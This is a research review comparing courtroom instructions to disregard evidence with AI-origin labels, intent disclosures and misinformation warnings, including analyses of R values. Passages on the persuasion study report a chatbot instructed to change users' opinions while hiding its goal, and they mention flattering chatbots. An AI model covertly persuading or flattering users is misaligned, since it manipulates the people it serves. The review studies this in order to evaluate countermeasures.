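Courts exclude some evidence, such as rumours or a defendant's old convictions, because jurors might give it too much weight. They exclude other evidence because the police broke the law to get it. Judges normally keep such evidence out of the trial, but a witness may mention it before anyone can object. The judge can then start again with a new jury, which is expensive, or tell the jurors to disregard what they heard. A related "limiting" instruction lets jurors use evidence for one purpose only. They may, for example, consider a defendant's criminal record when deciding whether to believe his testimony, but not when deciding whether he committed the crime.

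According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), judges generally expect jurors who are told to disregard evidence to behave as if they had never heard it. That is, they expect the instruction to neutralize the evidence (R = 0).

Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* explains that American courts have presumed since at least 1880 that jurors follow instructions. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption again in 2023. Many judges don't believe it, and Justice Robert Jackson called it "unmitigated fiction" in 1949. The Supreme Court makes exceptions for evidence it considers too powerful for jurors to disregard, such as an involuntary confession, or one defendant's confession that incriminates another. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) quotes the Court's 1987 justification that the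 presumption is a practical compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant, not a certainty.

### How much influence remains?

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not eliminate the shift. In a passage that Sklansky quotes, they describe the remaining effect as small but robust. Some of the evidence may have had little effect to begin with, so a small average doesn't show that the instructions removed much.

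A more recent experiment makes it possible to calculate R for one strong piece of evidence. For Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant*, Americans listened to a five-minute summary of the case against Jason Wells, a fictional employee accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The evidence was deliberately ambiguous. Some participants also heard about a wiretapped phone call, recorded without a warrant, in which Wells admitted the theft. The published odds imply these conviction rates:

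| What participants heard | Voted guilty | R |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | n/a |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | 100% |
| Wiretap and a plain instruction to disregard it | 82% | 69% |
| Wiretap and an explanation that it violated his constitutional rights | 83% | 70% |
| Wiretap and a request to make an effort, because disregarding it is difficult | 75% | 49% |
| Wiretap and a 50-cent bonus for matching the majority of people who never heard it | 75% | 51% |

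All four instructions reduced convictions, but none brought them down to the level in the group that never heard the wiretap. The differences between the instructions could be due to chance, since each group had only about 88 people. The wiretap may have been more persuasive than the 38-point increase suggests, because the conviction rate can't rise much above 94%. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this ceiling, R for the plain instruction is 51% instead of 69%.

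The bonus was a poor test of whether people could disregard the wiretap if they had a motive to. It went to people who voted guilty, because 56% of those who never heard the wiretap had voted that way. Someone who correctly guessed how that group had voted would have convicted Wells even if the wiretap had not influenced them.

Engel and colleagues originally planned to study previous convictions, which American courts usually keep from jurors. In five versions of the case, with different witnesses and different past offences, the defendant's record did not significantly increase guilty verdicts. An instruction to disregard such evidence would therefore have little influence to remove.

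### Can an instruction backfire?

In the 1950s, the University of Chicago's jury project asked mock jurors how much compensation to award after a car collision. Some learned that the defendant had insurance, which is tempting to consider because the defendant won't have to pay personally. Sandberg and colleagues report that jurors awarded more when the judge told them to disregard the insurance than when they heard about it without objection.

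One explanation is Daniel Wegner's 1994 theory of *ironic mental control*. To keep a thought out of mind, people deliberately look for other things to think about, while a mostly automatic process checks whether the unwanted thought has come back. The search takes effort and can break down when people are distracted or overloaded, but the checking continues and keeps bringing the thought to mind. *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Hougham, 2011) describes an experiment in which people spent five minutes trying not to think about a white bear. Once they were free to think about it, the bear came to mind much more often than it did for people who had not first tried to suppress the thought.

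The other common explanation is *reactance*, Jack Brehm's term for the urge to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. Jurors expect to decide for themselves which facts matter. When a judge forbids them to consider one, they may want to use it more.

As Hougham points out, both theories predict that jurors will rely on the forbidden evidence, so that result alone can't show which is right. But ironic control predicts that mental overload will make the problem worse, while reactance predicts that a sterner order will. In a 1977 experiment by Wolf and Montgomery, inadmissible testimony biased verdicts after a strong admonition but not after a weak one, which favours reactance. Sklansky doubts that the result applies to sensible instructions, because the objection to the testimony made so little sense. Demaine (2008) found the opposite pattern, with mock jurors following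 an elaborate instruction to disregard a police officer's testimony but not a brief one.

Ironic control is also only a partial explanation, because it accounts for why a confession keeps coming to mind but not why jurors would use it in reaching a verdict. Sklansky distinguishes forgetting evidence, which nobody can do on command, from not using it. A juror can remember a confession and still leave it out when weighing the case.

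Instructions to disregard evidence seem to backfire only occasionally. Going by Sklansky's summaries of 33 published mock-juror studies, they backfired in about five. Jurors can also overcorrect, as people do with other biases. Hougham describes a 1997 study by Schul and Goren in which people told to ignore strong evidence judged the defendant less guilty than people who had read weak evidence.

### Does it matter why the evidence is inadmissible?

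Jurors are more likely to follow an instruction to disregard evidence when the judge gives a *substantive* reason, which casts doubt on the evidence itself, than a *procedural* one, which concerns only how the evidence was obtained or presented. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested this in a 1997 experiment that Hougham describes. Psychology students read a summary of a murder trial with weak, circumstantial evidence. Three of the four versions also included a recording of the defendant confessing to the murder, from a police wiretap in an unrelated case. The judge allowed the recording in one version, excluded it as unreliable in another, and excluded it in the third because the police had obtained it illegally.

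Of the students who never read about the wiretap, 24% voted to convict, as did 24% of those who read that the recording was unreliable, so R was 0%. Equal percentages don't replace an equivalence test, but the instruction clearly worked far better than usual. Students who read that the recording was illegal convicted more often. They also tended to see later evidence as pointing to guilt, although they did not give the wiretap as a reason for their verdict.

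Kassin and Sommers explained the difference with their "just verdict" hypothesis. Jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so they use whatever information seems relevant and reliable, even if the law forbids it, such as a confession that the police recorded without a warrant. On this view, jurors disobey on purpose. Engel and colleagues' results fit this view, since participants were no less likely to convict when told that the wiretap violated the defendant's constitutional rights than when given only the plain instruction.

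Deliberate disobedience can't be the whole explanation. In a 1997 study by Kassin and Sukel, described in The Jury Expert, some mock jurors rated a confession as less voluntary and believed it had not affected their decision, but they were still more likely to convict than jurors who had not read a confession. They don't seem to have chosen to use the confession, so this looks like mental contamination.

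The meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues is consistent with Kassin and Sommers's experiment. Instructions were less successful when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegal, and more successful when the judge gave another reason, such as that the evidence was unreliable. But Hougham reports that only three of the tests included an explanation that the evidence was unreliable. And in a 1995 study by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors disregarded a previous conviction when the judge just told them to, but not when the judge also explained the legal rule.

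### Suspicion and a four-part package

Jurors may also discount evidence if they suspect the motives of the person who introduced it. Steven Fein and his colleagues tested this in two studies published in 1997. In one, some participants read a newspaper article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating information about the defendant.

In the other, a prosecutor drew out inadmissible hearsay, a second-hand report of what someone said outside court. One group read an ordinary objection. For another group, the defence lawyer added that the prosecutor had known the answer would be inadmissible, and the judge warned that lawyers sometimes introduce such evidence to manipulate jurors. This group's verdicts were similar to those of people who never heard the hearsay. The group also thought the hearsay was less likely to be true than the other groups that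 heard it did.

Hougham notes that two authority figures expressed suspicion immediately after the testimony, so participants may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted. The full method would also be hard to use in a real trial. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a judge has to appear impartial and that questioning one side's motives would be grounds for appeal, although a defence lawyer could question them.

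Sandberg and colleagues combined suspicion with three other methods. The defendant in their case had shot a man in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. The package had these parts:

- Before the trial, jurors committed themselves to disregarding inadmissible evidence.
- They also gave advice on how future jurors could disregard it.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
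- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

In the first experiment, 322 people received different combinations of the four parts, and everyone received the standard instruction. The researchers estimated that 52% would convict with none of the parts and 40% with all four. Of the 15 effects they tested, including each part's own effect, only the interaction between all four was significant. This is weak support for the full package because they didn't correct for the number of tests. If none of the parts did anything, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 54%. In the coding they used, a positive interaction also raises the estimated acquittal rate for people who received none of the parts, so it isn't specific evidence for the full package.

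The second experiment compared four groups, with 624 people in total:

| Group | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Never heard about the old conviction | 43.5% |
| Heard about it, no objection | 44.7% |
| Heard about it, standard instruction | 46.5% |
| Heard about it, instruction and four-part package | 37.2% |

The package reduced convictions by 9.3 points compared with the standard instruction. This difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction (p = 0.049), but not in the more common two-sided test (p = 0.098). There was also no significant difference in a test comparing all four groups.

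A bigger problem is that the old conviction raised the conviction rate by only 1.2 points. The package had almost no influence to remove, so R is meaningless, and the formula gives 250% for the standard instruction. Yet people who received the package convicted less often than people who never heard about the old conviction. If this difference is real, the package may have made jurors more lenient in general. For example, the defence lawyer's remark was an argument that the prosecution had a weak case, which could persuade jurors to acquit whether or not they were thinking about the old conviction.

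### Do judges do better?

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information*, gave judges fictional cases and found that they often struggled to disregard inadmissible evidence, despite their legal training and experience in deciding what to exclude. Examples included demands revealed in a settlement conference and a conversation protected by attorney–client privilege. A settlement demand is a number, so it may also have anchored the judges' own estimates.

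The judges were better at disregarding an improperly obtained statement that the court had excluded. The blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011) reports that 17.7% of the judges who did not know about the statement convicted, compared with 20.7% of those who did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

By contrast, mock jurors in the Wells wiretap case who received a plain instruction to disregard the confession convicted 26 percentage points more often than those who never heard it. Judges may be more willing than jurors to enforce a rule that sometimes lets guilty people go free. But the two results don't show that judges are better at disregarding evidence, because the cases were different and the statement in the judges' case may have been less convincing than a recorded confession.

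### Do instructions work well enough?

Sklansky argues that evidentiary instructions probably work, though imperfectly, and that lawyers and psychologists have dismissed them too easily. All legal reasoning requires people to set some facts aside and base decisions on others. Even if jurors fit the evidence into a story, as a popular theory holds, he thinks they could still drop a piece of evidence, because they revise their stories throughout a trial.

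He also thinks the experiments make instructions look less effective than they are. Some compared jurors who heard both the evidence and an instruction with jurors who heard neither, and had no group that heard the evidence alone. Like the first experiment with the Carter deepfake, they can show that an instruction failed to neutralize the evidence, but not whether it reduced the evidence's influence.

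Other studies used poor instructions. In one about a bank robbery, the judge told jurors to use the verdict from the defendant's earlier trial for another offence only to help identify the robber. Jurors could follow this instruction and still infer that a man with a previous conviction was more likely to be guilty. Researchers have also treated a non-significant effect as proof that an instruction did nothing.

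Unlike real jurors, most mock jurors never discuss the case with anyone. In a 1994 study by Kerwin and Shaffer, an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed to work completely for mock jurors who deliberated and only partly for those who didn't. Deliberation changed their verdicts but not their private beliefs. That result is good enough for a court, which needs only a lawful verdict, but a label on a false video should change what viewers believe.

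Sklansky also suspects publication bias, because many researchers expect instructions to fail and find it satisfying to prove the courts wrong. He cites a 1973 study at the London School of Economics in which an instruction eliminated the effect of a previous conviction. Later authors described its results as mixed, or even as showing no benefit. But he sees no strong reason to think that using mock jurors biases results in one direction, since comparisons have found that mock jurors reason much like real ones.

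Sklansky considers an instruction good enough if the errors it leaves are minor compared with the other errors juries make. By this standard, whether an instruction works depends heavily on how strong the evidence is. A plain instruction about the Wells wiretap left convictions at 82% instead of 56%, which is not a minor error, whereas evidence of previous convictions had little effect in recent experiments even without an instruction. Courts may therefore be able to trust instructions mostly when the evidence would have little effect anyway. The Supreme Court's exceptions for some confessions fit this pattern.

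### How similar are AI labels?

An AI-origin label on a written argument resembles a procedural reason for disregarding evidence, because it concerns only where the argument came from. Readers who want to reach the right conclusion may use the argument anyway, just as jurors use an illegally recorded confession. This could help explain why labels made so little difference to AI-written policy messages. It also means that a high R doesn't always show that readers tried and failed to discount the message.

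For a video, the label "made by AI" can be a substantive reason to disregard it, because the label may mean that the events shown never happened. But viewers have to infer this, and the same label might appear on a genuine recording whose sound someone cleaned up with AI. The label "This event never happened" is much clearer. An intent disclosure, a notice about what the creator is trying to achieve, is closer to Fein's suspicion method.

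Giving people a substantive reason to disregard evidence doesn't always eliminate its influence. In the experiments with Carter and Whittaker, specific deepfake warnings left roughly 37% to 79% of the video's influence, whereas calling the wiretap unreliable left none on average. The just-verdict hypothesis doesn't explain this difference, because people who want an accurate verdict wouldn't rely on a confession they believe is forged. Perhaps people trust a judge's ruling more than a warning that seems to come from a platform. The format may matter too, since Kassin and Sommers's students read about the wiretapped confession rather than seeing or hearing it.

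Labels have an advantage in timing because they can appear before the content, while a judge usually has to respond to something jurors have already heard. But an early warning may still need a reminder. In a 1992 experiment by Yaacov Schul, which Hougham describes, people read eight pieces of information about a fictional person and later learned which to ignore. Telling them beforehand that some might be invalid helped only when they also came across a bizarre item partway through, which reminded them of the warning. A label that stays on the screen provides a constant reminder and identifies the item in question. However, the warning above the flattering chatbot also stayed visible and did not reliably change how people judged their own behaviour.

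Labels are probably less likely to backfire through reactance or ironic control than instructions to disregard evidence, because labels don't forbid people to use the content or tell them not to think about it. But jurors are better placed to correct their judgements, because they have a formal duty to decide fairly, a judge to tell them what to disregard, and other jurors to remind them. A person scrolling through social media usually has none of these.

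Researchers could improve the bonus in the Wells experiment to find out how often people use labelled content on purpose. They could pay participants for accurately estimating what percentage of people who never heard the wiretap voted guilty, and separately ask for their own verdict. Participants who correctly estimated 56% but still convicted Wells because of the wiretap would be choosing to use it. Those who estimated 80% would be unable to tell how the case looked without it. The same method would work for a labelled video or article.

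## Which disclosures reduce influence more?

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to make them believe roughly halves its influence, while telling them that it is an AI makes almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two disclosures in one experiment in July 2026, using the same chatbot and 60 British policy issues. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, by 13.1 points with an AI-origin label, and by 6.3 points when people also learned the chatbot's intent and instructions.

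### What did the intent disclosure add?

Before the chat, both disclosure groups saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds. A banner then stayed above and below the chat window. The intent group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, and their banner repeated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

If people who had no conversation would have kept their views, R for the intent disclosure is 6.3 / 12.6, or 50%. The confidence interval for the difference between the group that saw the intent disclosure and the group that saw none is 4.4 to 9.2 points, so R could be between about 27% and 65%.

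The evidence that the AI-origin label made no practical difference is stronger than the equivalence test alone suggests. That test ruled out effects of more than 3.7 points, but the 90% interval allows a reduction of at most 1.97 points, so the label probably removed no more than 16% of the chatbot's influence. Equivalence tests also showed no meaningful effect on people's warmth towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

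Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because each issue had about 25 people, spread over three groups, and their method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average. The similar reductions for the more persuadable half of the issues (7.6 points) and the less persuadable half (6.2 points) are more convincing.

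About a fifth of the intent group did not remember the disclosure. If the disclosure had no effect on them, it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who remembered it, which leaves an R of about 35%. On average, even those who remembered it moved towards a position they knew the chatbot was pushing.

Some of that movement may be reasonable, because the chatbot used facts and evidence to make its case. But some of its claims may have been wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took its instructions from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 62% of GPT-4o's checkable claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. Knowing that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them identify the false claims.

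### Persuasion knowledge

The usual explanation for such results comes from research on advertising. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Someone who hears a stranger praise a car will probably take the praise less seriously after learning that the stranger sells cars. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes *persuasion knowledge* as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

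An AI-origin label gives people little reason to use this knowledge. People ask chatbots for recipes and train times, so learning that they are talking to one doesn't suggest that anybody is trying to change their mind, or in which direction. An intent disclosure meets more of the conditions for avoiding mental contamination, because it gives people a motive to resist and shows them the direction of the bias. They still don't know how much the chatbot has changed their views, which may be one reason why the correction is incomplete.

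People's responses fit this account. On a seven-point scale, the intent group scored 0.71 points higher than the AI-label group on questions about whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They also reported arguing against it more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5% of them wrote phrases such as "I disagree", compared with 7.5% of the AI-label group. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. However, the researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so the answers can't show that recognising the persuasion attempt caused the resistance.

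Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and even people who saw no disclosure tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal may therefore have mattered more than learning the goal itself. If so, an honest campaign that disclosed its intent would lose less influence than this one did, because it would have no such instruction to reveal. The researchers can't separate the effects of disclosing the goal, the method and the concealment, since the card disclosed all three.

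Studies of sponsored posts and articles offer some support for the model, since a sponsorship notice reveals a commercial purpose. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that such notices increased persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered people's opinion of the brand. *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs* (van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues, 2016) reported two small experiments in which people resisted both by arguing back and by feeling negative about the post. However, *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (Boerman and Van Reijmersdal) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that few people notice the disclosures, and that the effects on brand attitudes and purchase intentions are inconsistent.

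### When more information doesn't help

Disclosing how a message works does not always remove its influence. *Microtargeting* means matching political advertisements to the characteristics of individual people. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed 1,767 people real political advertisements from Facebook. Some matched the participants' level of openness to new experiences, and half of these came with a pop-up warning that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

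Without the pop-up, people rated the matching advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive on a five-point scale than the others, depending on the study. The pop-up lowered the ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues conclude from equivalence tests that this effect is practically zero, but the tests treated any effect within 0.126 points of zero as negligible. That limit is 59 to 85% of the targeting advantage, so a pop-up could have removed more than half of the advantage and still passed the test. The small drop in ratings therefore doesn't establish that the targeting advantage stayed intact.

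The ratings included how much people liked each advertisement, which is different from whether it changed their views. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought the warning confirmed that the advertisement suited them. Participants also learned little about intent from the warning, since everybody knows that political advertisements try to persuade.

The warnings about flattering chatbots are harder to reconcile with the persuasion knowledge model. They described the chatbot's behaviour and the direction of its bias, but users who read them were about as sure as before that they were in the right. Perhaps people are more motivated to resist a campaign than to resist someone who agrees with them. This could also explain why a warning that a chatbot favoured the opposing party reduced persuasion, and why suspicion of a lawyer's motives helped mock jurors disregard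 hearsay.

The intent disclosure result also comes from a single encounter with one model, GPT-5.6-terra, and one style of argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. They expect the disclosure might become less effective as people get used to it. However, participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. People outside a study could read the card and leave, which would reduce the campaign's influence further.

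The chatbot's operator also chooses what to disclose, so an operator who wants to mislead people can state a harmless purpose on the card. Users might then trust the chatbot more than they would have without a disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

An AI-origin label on an image can reduce belief about as much as a warning that the content is misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on real social media posts with misleading AI-made images, in experiments with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and 4,356 that December. Each person saw one post, with or without a small banner under the image.

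In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. The difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could easily be due to chance. The wording of these labels varied in several ways at once, so in the second experiment the researchers combined standard phrases about how the image was made with a statement that it "could mislead people". The averages and interactions they published imply roughly these effects for each label:

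| Label in the second experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Edited or digitally altered | −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | −0.21 |
| Generated using AI | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

The two kinds of information worked best together, although their combined effect was no larger than the sum of their separate effects. Participants rated the AI label as more helpful than the "could mislead" label for judging whether the content was true. This makes sense for an image that seems to show a real event, because viewers can infer from the AI label that nobody photographed the event, but have to guess what is wrong with an image labeled "could mislead people".

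The labels differed more in their effects on engagement, at least in the first experiment. The three labels that didn't mention AI made people less willing to share or like the post, while "AI-generated" had no significant effect on either. In the second experiment, "AI-generated" reduced willingness to share by 0.07 standard deviations and "altered" by 0.09, but neither effect was statistically significant. So it isn't clear that avoiding the term "AI" makes a label discourage sharing more.

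These experiments show which labels lowered belief, but not how much influence remained, because every participant saw a post and there was no comparison group that hadn't. The results may also be out of date. Many Americans were unfamiliar with generative AI in 2023, and Wittenberg and colleagues note that people may distinguish more clearly between the labels as they learn about the technology. Some participants said they missed the banner at first, which would happen more often in a busy feed.

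### Fact-checkers' warnings

The evidence for veracity warnings is older and more extensive. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) analysed 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw them on most of the false posts. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), the warnings reduced belief in the false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%.

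The 27.6% reduction in belief is relative to people who saw the posts without warnings, not to a no-exposure baseline, so it doesn't mean that R is 72.4%.

Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Martel and Rand offer several explanations for why the warnings worked on this group. People may distrust how fact-checkers choose which posts to check but accept that they can recognise a false one. The warning might also prompt readers to look for other signs that the headline is false, which doesn't require trusting whoever issued it. Finally, some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to signal their political loyalty.

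Spearing and colleagues note that platforms increasingly rely on users to flag misleading content. This could make warnings less effective. In a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues, described in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), warnings attributed to fact-checkers discouraged people from sharing false stories more than warnings attributed to news media, the public or AI. Evidence from other studies is mixed, though, and warnings from users might reach more posts or seem less partisan to people who distrust experts.

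### Before, during or after?

There are good arguments for warning people before they see something misleading and for warning them afterward. An early warning lets them prepare counterarguments, while a later one can address the exact claim they have just read, which makes it easier to understand what was wrong. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) briefly review the evidence in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They report that studies disagree about which approach is better, but that the two seem similarly effective overall.

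Research on eyewitness memory supports the same conclusion. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes many studies in which warnings given before or after misinformation made people less likely to adopt false details. Telling participants the study's real purpose is especially effective. The effect of corrections may fade, though. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), corrections became less effective over a week but did not backfire.

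Less is known about warnings that stay visible while people look at the content. The intent disclosure appeared on a card before the chat and on a banner during it, so either could explain its success. The flattering chatbot's banner failed, which suggests that keeping a warning visible isn't enough by itself.

Timing is also hard to separate from content. A forewarning usually describes a general danger, while a correction addresses a particular claim, so comparing them tests both at once. Walter and Murphy's averages for forewarnings and rebuttals have this problem. A cleaner test would give people the same intent disclosure before, during or after the same conversation. Results from the group told afterward would show whether people can remove an influence they had no chance to resist.

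### A warning followed by a correction

Explaining AI's weaknesses in advance can make misinformation seem less credible. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* reports reductions of 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations from short explanations and reminders across the studies it reviews. But Spearing, Gile and colleagues found that people can trust AI less in general and still rely on what it writes.

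The researchers conducted two experiments, with 603 and 620 Americans. Most participants read a misleading article, written largely by ChatGPT, which argued that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone, and then rated their agreement with seven related statements. A control group read a harmless text instead, providing a baseline for agreement without exposure to the article.

In the first experiment, some people read a 174-word passage on why AI can be biased or wrong, then read the article. Others read the article first and then saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but neither warning significantly reduced the article's influence on people's reasoning.

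In the second experiment, the passage grew to 301 words and included examples of how AI invents experts and statistics, which the new article did too. Another group read a 77-word correction after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and listed common criticisms of the economic theory. A third group read both. R can be estimated from the published test statistics in the same way as for the hit-and-run videos:

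| Warning or correction | Experiment | R |
|---|---|---|
| One-line disclaimer, after the article | 1 | about 90% |
| Passage on AI's weaknesses, before the article | 1 | about 89% |
| Longer passage, before the article | 2 | about 70% |
| Correction, after the article | 2 | about 57% |
| Longer passage and correction | 2 | about 24% |

Spearing, Gile and colleagues write that only the combination eliminated the article's influence, and the later deepfake paper repeats this, but the data don't establish it. The group that read both did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.142), but an estimated quarter or so of the influence remained. Even if the article's original effect were known exactly, R could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 56%. The researchers' Bayes factor is also weak evidence, since the data are only about twice as likely if the article had no remaining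 influence as if it had some.

The evidence is stronger that the combination worked better than either part alone. The passage by itself removed an estimated 30% of the influence and the correction 43%. Together they removed 76%, about the sum of their separate effects. So the passage may have helped a little even without the correction, although its separate effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The experiment doesn't show that distrusting AI made people more receptive to the correction.

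The researchers suggest that people who had read only the passage didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. Discrediting a source may work better when people already know which claims to doubt. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested discrediting a source straight after the misinformation. Spearing, Gile and colleagues report that pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record in this way reduced people's reliance on its claims. They also cite a study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which it made no difference whether a correction blamed deliberate deception or an honest mistake. Once people know a specific claim is false, information about intent may not add much.

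### What must someone know to issue each disclosure?

The more effective disclosures usually require knowledge that is harder to obtain. Software can add an AI-origin label if it recognises a mark in the file, but a person may need hours to check whether a claim is true, and by then many people may have seen the post. An intent disclosure needs no fact-checking, so it is useful for arguments that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, but it requires knowing the chatbot's instructions, which usually only the operator does. The studies measured different outcomes, so we can't rank all the effects below on a single scale.

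| Disclosure | What people learn | Measured effect | What the issuer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-origin label | AI made the content or is writing the replies | Probably removed no more than 16% of a chatbot's influence; lowered belief in misleading images by 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations | How someone made the content |
| General warning about AI errors | AI can be biased or wrong | R of about 70 to 90% for a misleading article | That AI was involved |
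| Notice of microtargeting | The advertisement's style suits their personality | Lowered persuasiveness ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points out of 5 | The reader's personality and the advertisement's style |
| Fact-checker's warning | This post is false or misleading | Lowered belief in false posts by 27.6% and sharing by 24.6% | Whether the claim is true |
| Specific deepfake warning | This video is a forgery | R of roughly 37 to 79% | That the video is a forgery |
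| Correction with reasons | The article's evidence is wrong, and why critics reject its theory | R of about 57%, or 24% after a general warning | Which evidence is wrong and what the counterarguments are |
| Intent disclosure | The position the chatbot is promoting, its method and its orders to hide the goal | R of about 50% | The operator's actual instructions |

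## How do labels change trust in accurate and unlabelled content?

AI-origin labels often lower belief in true claims as well as false ones, and labelling only some AI content can make people trust the rest slightly more. Whether a label does more good than harm therefore depends on the mix of true and false content people see. Suppose 1,000 posts carry an AI label that makes 3 in every 100 readers stop believing each post. If 100 of the posts are false, someone who reads all 1,000 will, on average, believe 3 fewer falsehoods and 27 fewer truths. If 900 are false, that reader will believe 27 fewer falsehoods and 3 fewer truths.

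### True claims with an AI label

People rate headlines as less accurate when a label attributes them to AI, even if the headlines are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. For each story, people saw either the original headline or one by ChatGPT. An AI label on ChatGPT's headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. A "False" label lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the AI label roughly cancelled that advantage.

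Part of the loss seems to come from people assuming that AI did everything. In a second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, the label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label lowered ratings when they explained that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and lowered them about as much when they explained nothing. A label that describes what AI actually did might therefore avoid some of the loss.

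Research on images is more divided. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe political news posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. In the experiments in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images affected whether people thought a human had made the image, but not whether they thought it was truthful. Li, Yang and Yu also found no significant overall effect of AI labels on credibility, though with 236 participants they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Altay and Gilardi found.

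Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested what labels do to a whole feed. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, mostly photographs, and half of each kind made false claims. A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw "AI-generated" labels, with some deliberate labelling errors in one group. Compared with the control group, these two groups together responded as follows:

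| Post | Change when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More people recognised it as false (84.9% instead of 82.1%) |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Overall, people believed 28% of the false claims with or without labels, while their belief in true claims fell from 43% to 41% with labels. Labels reduced belief in false posts with AI images but increased belief in false posts with human-made images, such as real photographs taken out of context, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If labels had the same effects on a real platform, they would reduce overall belief in false claims only where AI made more than about half of the misleading images.

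This estimate is rough because it relies on rounded percentages. The task was also unusual. Participants knew they were looking for false claims, and they rejected most of the true ones. The researchers found too few true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true.

### Can a label make misinformation more credible?

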